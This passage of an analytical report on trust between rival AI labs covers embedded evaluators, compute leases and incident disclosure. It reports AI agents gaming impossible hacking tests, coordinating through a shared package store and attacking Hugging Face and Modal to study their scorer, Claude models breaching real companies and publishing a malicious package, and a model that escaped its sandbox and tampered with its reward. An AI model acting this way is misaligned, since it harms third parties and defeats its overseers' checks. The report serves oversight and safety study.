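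IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that six METR staff received company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues who work on risk. It can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

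OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will help to monitor training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

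Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give enough detail for a comparison.

| | Team and term | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Redactions in categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Redactions of confidential information, including evidence; restrictions on using what employees say |
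| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Redactions of non-public information; no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along, and will report what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap for a rival, because Lab A already has some idea of what B has released and wants to know about B's unreleased model.

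The rule on employees is nearly as important. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as explaining that it cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo about a secret training run, Apollo could publish this only if it found the run in the records or OpenAI confirmed it. Apollo can still tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

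In September Altman, like Amodei, had promised employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz is glad the pilot exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but calls it a retreat. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to something better, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with broader access in early 2027.

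Anthropic's example led Altman to make a matching promise within a day, but OpenAI's practice two months later was weaker. A lab that had relied on that promise would have been somewhat disappointed but not deceived about what OpenAI was doing, because the evaluators themselves published the terms.

Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, which commits companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but this can involve much less than having evaluators work on site. METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have joined its pilot risk assessments and given it access to models. xAI is not on the list, even though Musk backed Amodei's proposal. If B admits outsiders only occasionally, A's information about B will be just as infrequent.

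### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic with different amounts of access, so its reviews are a useful test of what an outsider can find out.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. It bases this on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A rival that read only the public version would have had to trust Anthropic on much of this.

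Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR had its new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

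The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival could not have discovered this alone. But the reassuring part of the review will not last, since a model that is safe mainly because it lacks ability becomes less safe as it grows more capable.

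In November, with much deeper access than before, METR reported on a second risk, that AI might automate AI research and so speed up progress beyond anyone's control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about the evidence because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

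Suppose Lab A and Lab B had agreed to stop when either crossed such a threshold. If A asked whether B had crossed it, the best answer available from people who had seen B's internal data would be "plausibly", and B could honestly deny it. Anthropic's risk report also lists a change to this threshold since the previous report. An evaluator can check whether a company has kept its rules, but if the company can rewrite them, a rival needs to know about that too. A cruder limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, might work better for a joint pause, even if it tracked danger less closely.

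### Comparisons that anyone can read

Labs that cannot see an evaluator's private findings can still consult public comparisons of each other. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades the leading companies. Its questionnaire for the index asked companies whether outsiders had tested a particular model before release, who they were and which dangers they had tested for (Future of Life Institute, 2025). OpenAI answered that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model, and that they had received both early versions and the one it planned to release.

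Every company answers the same questions, so the questionnaire exposes differences that a company's own announcements can obscure. But the companies describe themselves, and a "yes" can mean months of testing or a few days. The answers are also about models before release, so they help little in judging whether a company is holding back its next one.

Better comparisons come from sending similar testers to different companies. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, and had also found several. Ranking the two companies on this basis would be rash, because the number of vulnerabilities found depends on the testers'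 skill and on what the company lets them attack. But it is reasonable to conclude that neither company should be confident of catching its own models misbehaving, so neither can vouch for them to a rival.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access in embedded evaluation. If METR's test at Anthropic can't be repeated at OpenAI, each company may pass its own test without anyone learning which is safer.

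### Whether labs can trust the evaluators

Companies choose who evaluates them, and they can choose people they are friends with. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre it works from also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses cash from the labs but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces ten million dollars of METR's recent funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a charitable funder whose main backers are investors in Anthropic.

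These are fair reasons for caution, but METR's public record counts against the charge that it is simply Anthropic's friend. It accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家, and Anthropic doesn't pay it. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the small sample and framing of a staff survey used in the report. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would not have published this. Still, METR's October and November reviews agreed that the risk was low, even though they criticised Anthropic's evidence. A finding that would force Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model would be a much harder test of METR's independence.

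For trust between labs, the opinion of Anthropic's competitors matters most. In September, sceptics in the industry told Olson that METR's ties to Anthropic would rule it out for them. Two months later, OpenAI gave METR access. OpenAI set METR a narrower task than Anthropic had, but evidently did not regard it as a rival's agent.

The shortage of evaluators is a harder problem to answer. Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and doubts that METR could even record what Anthropic is doing. METR can probably afford to grow, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Larger firms could supply many more people. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But Accenture is paid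 to help businesses and governments use AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

Gyges also rejects the comparison with banking, which both Amodei and Anthropic have used. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, who works for the government, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei's proposal for a law, made two months after Gyges wrote, would partly meet this objection. Even without such a law, expelling an evaluator would be conspicuous. If Lab B expelled its evaluators, Lab A would have good reason to stop waiting, though B would presumably do this only once it was ready to race.

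An evaluator can also become a risk to the labs that admit it. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare them better, but it also holds confidential information about both. It has disclosed two security incidents from 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its public-facing systems. METR believes neither exposed anything sensitive. OpenAI requires its assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods, which should make it harder for a researcher to study one lab's secrets and then take a job at another.

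Checking therefore moves some of the trust from rivals to evaluators. This can still be worthwhile, because A may need less trust in the evaluator than it would have needed in B. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will keep its promise, but will go on waiting only if the chance is at least 2/3, as in the earlier assurance game. An evaluator who would catch 80% of breaches, and never raises a false alarm, reports that all is well. The chance that B is keeping its promise rises to

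0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%

and A can wait. If A suspects a one-in-four chance that the evaluator would cover up for B, the evaluator in effect catches only 60% of breaches. The result is then 71%, which is still enough. If A puts the chance of a cover-up at one in two, the result is 62.5% and A should stop waiting. With these numbers, the evaluator has to catch at least half of all breaches.

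A second evaluator can make up for doubts about the first. If there is a 50% chance that lab B is complying, and each evaluator would independently catch 40% of breaches, two clean reports raise that chance to about 74%. But the calculation fails if both evaluators see only the files that B has selected, because then they will miss the same things.

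## Whether buying compute from a rival builds trust

Some labs already rent computers from a rival, and so depend on it with no evaluator in between. If Lab A runs its products on Lab B's chips, B could badly hurt A by switching them off. A may have accepted that risk because it trusts B, or because it had no other supplier.

SpaceX's lease to Anthropic is a good case to study because the two companies' leaders had no prior friendship. In February 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that Anthropic was "evil" and "misanthropic". Three months later, he rented Anthropic the Colossus 1 data centre, one of his most valuable assets, as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (2026).

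### The lease and its changing terms

Colossus 1, near Memphis, Tennessee, has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) and more than 300 megawatts of capacity. Musk's company xAI built it in 2024 to train Grok. Anthropic needed the capacity quickly and had been limiting how much its customers could use Claude. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter.

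SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, disclosed the price of its computing deal with Anthropic on 20 May in its filing for a stock market listing. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, and either company can leave on 90 days' notice (filing quoted in Willison, 2026). Bloomberg put the total at nearly $45 billion (*Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

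Eight days later Musk described a much shorter lease. *How long is Anthropic’s lease with SpaceX?* (2026) quotes him calling it a "180 day lease", after which either side could end it with 90 days' notice. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* pointed out that SpaceX had not mentioned a six-month lease in its filing. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the companies' filings and finds that SpaceX's final prospectus, in June, allowed notice only after an initial three months. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk may have meant the lease's minimum length.

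In October Anthropic filed for its own listing and described a much larger arrangement.

| Date and source | Capacity | Price | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May, Anthropic's announcement | All of Colossus 1, over 220,000 GPUs | Not stated | Not stated |
| 12 June, SpaceX's final prospectus | About 325,000 GPUs in Colossus and Colossus II | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | On 90 days' notice after three months |
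| 26 October, Anthropic's filing | Several agreements, with full delivery expected in December | About $3.1 billion a month, up to $120.5 billion in all | On 90 days' notice after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

The new monthly rate is about two and a half times the old one. The $120.5 billion is a maximum, because either company could end one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May.

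### Musk's change of mind

Musk said he approved the deal after talking to Anthropic's executives and finding that "no one set off my evil detector". He thought better of them after meeting them, which fits the view that acquaintance creates trust. But his opinion of Anthropic changed just as it became a very valuable customer, and either change could have helped cause the other.

Musk went further in July. After a user on X wrote that Musk could "kill" Anthropic if he wanted to, Musk replied that he had been "clearly wrong" about the company and that it was currently the leader in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). He then promised, "I would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly," according to the Miami Herald. That promise does not rule out cutting Anthropic off in a way that does less harm.

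Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026), a French article, lists the precedents Musk offered for this promise. Tesla said in 2014 that it would not sue people who used its patents in good faith, and it later opened its charging network to competitors. Musk also said that SpaceX launches rivals' satellites without overcharging them. The launches are the closest parallel, because those rivals also pay Musk for something they can't easily get elsewhere. Begeek objects that he has also been aggressive towards rivals, for example by suing OpenAI.

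Musk's opinion has wavered since. On 11 November, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reported that he had ridiculed the company's fears about superintelligence. A week later, at the *New York Times* DealBook conference, he called its team principled and hard-working and said he rather liked them, according to the Chinese article *Anthropic要跑？马斯克急寻大租客* (字母AI, 2026). The investor Gene Munster had told Roytburg in May that the deal had an 80% chance of lasting two years. He attributed the other 20% to Musk, who "can change his mind".

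### The right to take the computers back

In May Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had kept the right to take back the computers if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg noted that the press release did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

It is still unclear whether SpaceX has the right to reclaim the compute, because the only public evidence for it is Musk's word. On 29 May, the staff of the SEC, the American securities regulator, asked SpaceX about filing the agreements publicly. SpaceX's lawyers answered that it did not have to, because the agreements were ordinary business and SpaceX did not substantially depend on them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 33 exhibits Anthropic attached to its October filing. They include financing agreements with Google, Amazon and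 the chip company Broadcom, but no contract with SpaceX.

SpaceX won't need such a clause once the initial periods end, because it can then give notice for any reason or none. Before that, the clause would let it end the lease early and without waiting 90 days. Those powers would matter a great deal to Anthropic, especially as Musk did not say who would decide what counts as harm to humanity.

### Money, leverage and mutual exposure

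A company might sell compute to a rival because it trusts the rival's intentions or because it wants the money. The buyer's dependence could also give the seller leverage, or both sides could have too much to lose to break the contract.

SpaceX's reasons for renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May were mostly financial. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* summarises an analysis by the Korean investment bank Mirae Asset, which found that the cluster combines three generations of Nvidia chips. In a large training run, every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so the newest chips wait for the oldest. xAI reportedly got only 11% of the cluster's theoretical computing power, while Meta and Google typically get 40% or more from theirs. Inference (answering customers' queries) needs much less coordination between chips,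 so Colossus 1 suited Anthropic well. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had also struggled to run the site together with its other data centres, because signals between them were too slow and the chips did not match.

SpaceX was also about to sell shares. The analysts Roytburg interviewed thought a famous AI customer would help investors see it as a cloud company like Amazon, and so value it more highly than a rocket company. Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research estimated that the lease would bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, most of it profit because SpaceX had already paid for the building and the chips. The contract turned out to be worth about $15 billion a year, for a larger number of GPUs.

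Musk's explanation is compatible with the analysts'. He wanted a tenant for the money, and his talks with Anthropic may explain why he accepted this one. SpaceX told the SEC that it could "easily" find other customers for the capacity. If so, he could have turned Anthropic away without losing much revenue, and his choice is weak evidence that he had stopped thinking it evil. But very few companies can rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs at once, and most of them are rivals too. SpaceX soon signed Google, which has paid it $920 million a month since October for about 110,000 GPUs. Musk has at times regarded Google DeepMind's Hassabis as an "evil genius", so he doesn't seem to need to trust a customer much.

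The lease also gives Musk leverage. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre currently controls what others can do with AI. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's computers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, for duplicate capacity, rebuilt systems and slower service. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows that SpaceX could end the lease in the spring of 2027, before most of the possible replacement capacity arrives.

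But ending the deal would also hurt SpaceX. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that renting compute to these two rivals now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

PitchBook's estimate of the cost of Anthropic's move, $3 billion to $5 billion, equals 2.4 to 4 months' rent at the original rate of $1.25 billion a month. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off and the computers stood empty for that long, SpaceX would lose roughly as much as Anthropic would spend on the move. If SpaceX found a new tenant within a month at the same price, it would lose at most $1.25 billion. This rough comparison leaves out the sales Anthropic would lose during the move and the effect on SpaceX's other tenants, who would have to wonder whether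 they would be cut off too.

Bargaining power may be shifting from SpaceX to Anthropic, its largest tenant. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026), Musk expects to have at least 13 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2027, and 字母AI reports that he wants to rent out roughly half of what SpaceX has. With that much capacity to fill, SpaceX can't casually end Anthropic's lease. When unconfirmed posts on X in November suggested that Anthropic would leave by the middle of 2027, Musk answered that he would be happy to have the compute back but expected the opposite. He later said that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts. Both remarks suggest that he is preparing to negotiate the next lease.

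Mutual exposure can keep the computers running, but it does less to solve Lab A's problem. Suppose Musk promised Anthropic that he would hold back a new Grok model for two months, then released it after one. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, that would not break the lease. Anthropic could threaten to move out, a far stronger sanction than a public complaint. But to carry out the threat, it would have to give up computers it needs just as the race had restarted.

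### Google as supplier and shareholder

Amodei mentioned buying compute from Google when explaining how well he gets on with Hassabis. These purchases bind Anthropic much more tightly than its lease from SpaceX does. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) cites the October filing, which includes a commitment to spend about $114.5 billion with Google through July 2033. If Anthropic uses less than it committed to, it must generally pay the difference. It can end the agreement only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic has also ordered $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity on Google's TPU chips for 2028 to 2031, some from Google and the rest from other providers.

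Google finances Anthropic too. Under an agreement signed in March 2026, it bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares, and Anthropic can ask it for up to $20 billion more until December 2030. The agreement limits Google's stake to 14.99%, though Google can waive this limit. Google also buys Anthropic's models.

Anthropic made itself vulnerable when it promised a competitor $114.5 billion and gave up the right to walk away. But it accepted very similar terms from Amazon, for $110 billion through April 2036, and also committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Amodei did not name either company's leaders among the rivals he trusts, so his friendship with Hassabis probably had little to do with the terms of the first deal.

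The shares could do more than the purchases to align the two companies, because Google gains when Anthropic does well. But at the 14.99% limit, Google would get only about 15 cents of every dollar added to Anthropic's value. The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives an idea of how much that might help. In its simplest version, five completely hostile teams have a 60% chance of causing a disaster. If each team owned 15% of whichever rival won, their enmity would fall from 1 to 0.85, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 53%. That improvement is small, and actual shareholdings run mostly in one direction, so Anthropic has no comparable reason to want Google to win.

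Some of Google's terms may even make caution harder. Google's further $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses the targets. The companies have blacked out the targets in the published contract, according to Rijo. Anthropic says it has always exceeded them. A lab that held back a finished model for a long time would earn less and might lose access to funding when it was already short of money, while its minimum payments would still fall due. In the two-lab game, this lowers S, a lab's payoff when it waits and its rival doesn't.

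OpenAI also buys from competitors. In 2025 it began using Google's cloud alongside others, and it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which trains its own models and owns a large part of OpenAI. OpenAI's founders had wanted someone other than Google to build powerful AI first, so renting Google's machines ten years later is unlikely to have required trust in Google's intentions.

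Google rents out compute and also rents it from others, including SpaceX. Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, reports that Google can end the SpaceX arrangement on 90 days' notice from 2027. The finance chief of Google's parent, Alphabet, calls its rented capacity "bridging capacity", according to 字母AI, and Google is spending heavily on its own data centres. The largest labs rent from each other mainly because they can't build fast enough.

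### What a supplier learns about a rival

Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "gain insight" into its business and compute needs, use this in their competitive strategies, and put their own needs first when compute is short (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The same reasoning applies to SpaceX.

A supplier can learn about a customer's work without reading its files, because it knows how many chips the customer has and how much electricity they draw, hour by hour. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips working in step for weeks, while inference rises and falls with users' working hours. A supplier could probably tell from this when a rival had begun a big run and roughly how big it was. It would learn much less about the training method or the quality of the model. If Anthropic uses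 Colossus 1 only for inference, as it seems to have planned in May, SpaceX mostly learns how heavily Claude is used.

Begeek adds that SpaceX's engineers can learn how to build and maintain data centres for a fast-growing AI company. This knowledge is useful to a company that trains its own models, and SpaceX will keep it after Anthropic moves out. Begeek also raises the risk of distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. Musk acknowledged during his lawsuit against OpenAI that AI companies generally do this to one another. But anyone with enough accounts can collect a model's answers, so owning the data centre makes distillation only slightly easier.

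A compute supplier could help with verification by confirming that the chips a lab rents from it were not being used for a large training run. However, Anthropic has built software that divides its work among several suppliers' chips, so no supplier sees all of it. A supplier's report is also less credible when it competes with the lab. If SpaceX, which sells Grok, reported that Anthropic had broken a pause, the other labs would want to hear it from a source that doesn't compete with Anthropic.

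### Whether a supplier could enforce a safety norm

A lab that supplies a rival with compute could punish it for breaking a shared safety norm by taking away the machines it uses to train and sell its models. Musk's claimed right to reclaim the compute is a crude version of this idea, which is attractive because labs have few other ways to punish a rival. The threat would discourage violations, as the fine does in the prisoner's dilemma.

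A 90-day notice period would be too slow to enforce a two-month promise. If Lab B broke the promise on the first day and the rival supplying its compute gave notice the same day, B would keep the compute for a month after the promise was due to end. The supplier would need a right to cut off access immediately. No lab should want to give a competitor that right without an agreed definition of a breach and a neutral party to decide whether one had occurred.

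SpaceX's commercial interests also make it a poor judge of whether Claude has harmed humanity. It competes with Anthropic, so it might welcome an excuse to find harm. But Anthropic provides over a third of SpaceX's revenue, so SpaceX might ignore a real breach to keep that income. Which motive is stronger would depend on the price of GPUs and the progress of Grok, not on how dangerous Claude is.

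A norm that compute suppliers enforced would also bind only the labs that rent most of their compute, such as Anthropic. Suppliers like SpaceX and Google own enough data centres to train their own models, so nobody could penalise them by cutting off their access.

A supplier could support a norm more gently by making restraint less expensive. For example, Google could agree to suspend Anthropic's minimum payments for training capacity during a joint pause that outside evaluators had confirmed. Anthropic would then lose less by waiting, and Google would have given up money to make that possible. Zinner mentions adjustments and exceptions to the minimums, but none for a pause.

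### Telling trust from convenience

Giving up profit would be a sign that SpaceX trusts Anthropic, but SpaceX hasn't visibly given up any. It rented out a data centre that it was using poorly, charged a high price, and asked for a short term in case it wanted the computers back. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes Musk as saying that the lease might end or be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price. 字母AI adds that he prefers to rent at close to the current market price because he expects compute to become more valuable. SpaceX made a small concession in the October terms by accepting longer initial periods, which prevent it from leaving until 2027, but it got a much higher rent in return.

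A tenant shows trust by taking a risk it could have avoided. Anthropic had few alternatives when it signed its lease with SpaceX in May, so signing revealed little about its opinion of Musk. It expanded the lease in the following months, after seeing how SpaceX behaved as a landlord, which is better evidence of confidence, though it was still short of compute. Anthropic was also preparing to depend less on its competitors. Forlini describes Anthropic Direct, a plan for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic alone, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. A prudent company would do this even if it thought its suppliers were honest, so the plan isn't evidence of distrust.

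The spring of 2027 should be more informative, because both companies will be free to end the deal. Another tenant may offer SpaceX more, or Musk may want the computers to train Grok. If SpaceX still supplies Anthropic until its replacement capacity is ready, Musk will have given something up to keep his July promise. If Anthropic has enough capacity elsewhere and still keeps important work in Memphis, it will have accepted a risk it could have avoided.

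Either would be evidence of trust, but of a narrow kind, since, as Hardin points out, people trust each other *to do* particular things. Anthropic may come to rely on SpaceX to keep the machines running through any quarrel and still have no idea whether Musk would keep a promise to hold back a finished model.

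## What rival developers tell each other about dangers

Suppose Lab A's testers find that its new model can persuade its monitoring software to overlook dangerous behaviour. Lab B's next model may well be able to do the same, so a warning could prevent an accident. But the warning would also reveal to B that A's model has a serious fault, and perhaps something about how A built it. B would still have that information if the two labs later fell out.

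Labs tell each other about dangers by publishing research, admitting to accidents, exchanging private warnings and, occasionally, testing each other's models. Publishing research is the easiest, because a lab can choose what to publish and when. Rivals sometimes write papers together. OpenAI (2025) mentions one by researchers from several labs, including Anthropic, on the "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The researchers concluded that reading this reasoning is a fragile but effective way to catch a model that is scheming.

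A lab can also publish a warning without giving away the materials behind it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training a model on 80 real training tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. The resulting model was willing to break out of a simulated test environment, attack simulated companies and tamper with its own reward. Rivals don't need to see Anthropic's tasks to conclude that they should check their own for loopholes.

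### The attack on Hugging Face

Developers find it harder to be open about accidents. In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

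According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents then noticed traces of each other in a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board, where about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate any flag without breaking into anything. But they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained the wrong way. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built the check they were worried about, so they could have handed in their calculated flags.

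OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. Axios adds that the agents had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs. Altman said the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training its models.

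OpenAI admitted responsibility quickly, within about a day of finding the evidence. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI, so the admission is only weak evidence of how open OpenAI would be if nobody else knew. OpenAI had more choice about whether to let in outsiders. It invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, for two days, and asked them back twice when they needed more data. They spent six days there in total and received about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had thought and done.

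METR's report, published on 26 August alongside OpenAI's, did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR admits in a footnote that its wish not to discourage other companies from calling in investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. A rival can therefore probably rely more on the report's facts than on its tone.

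Forlini points out that OpenAI's report left out the prompt it gave the agents. This is strange because OpenAI's prompt probably has little commercial value, since ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that companies can use as they are or adapt. The prompt could also be quite useful to other labs, because Anthropic later found that the wording of its own prompts had contributed to very similar accidents.

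### What other labs did with the news

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped running its hacking tests and began searching their records. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. It disclosed them on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search.

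In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so it was available. In another, an older model broke into a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic could perhaps have told only the victims, so its public admission is better evidence of openness than OpenAI's.

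By the end of August, Anthropic had strengthened its test environment because OpenAI's models had broken out through a previously unknown flaw, whereas its own had got online through a connection somebody had left open by mistake. It built software that stops a model trying to escape, and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It also asked outside testers to confirm that every task can be solved, which would have removed a main cause of the trouble at OpenAI. Another new rule is to tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since Claude had been told the latter when it wasn't true.

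Anthropic also used OpenAI's published details to build simulated versions of the Hugging Face attack, and thanked OpenAI for them. Disclosure is supposed to help rivals in this way. OpenAI's accident led Anthropic to find accidents of its own and then to build a new test, and Anthropic could do both without trusting OpenAI.

Other labs had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents.

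It is harder to say whether rivals used the attack to OpenAI's disadvantage. In July, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed several ways its own incidents differed, most of which made Anthropic look better. It said that it had found its incidents through its own review, that its models had not exploited a new vulnerability to get out, and that its newest model had stopped when it identified its target as real. Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

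In September Anthropic retracted much of this. Further tests suggested that Claude had tended to explain away good evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Even the newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Publicly withdrawing a flattering comparison with a main rival is uncomfortable for a company, so the retraction gives competitors more reason to believe Anthropic's next report. It also gives them reason to wait a few weeks before relying on the first version of that report.

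Amodei made the attack on Hugging Face one of his two main reasons for slowing down. He described OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. But he also wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, and that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. A company trying to win OpenAI's customers would have blamed the attack on OpenAI alone.

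### The Frontier Model Forum

Some warnings are too sensitive to publish. If Lab A finds a prompt that gets most models to explain how to produce a nerve agent, it would want to warn Lab B without revealing the prompt to the public. Labs share such warnings mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI companies set up in July 2023. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). Neither xAI nor any Chinese lab is a member.

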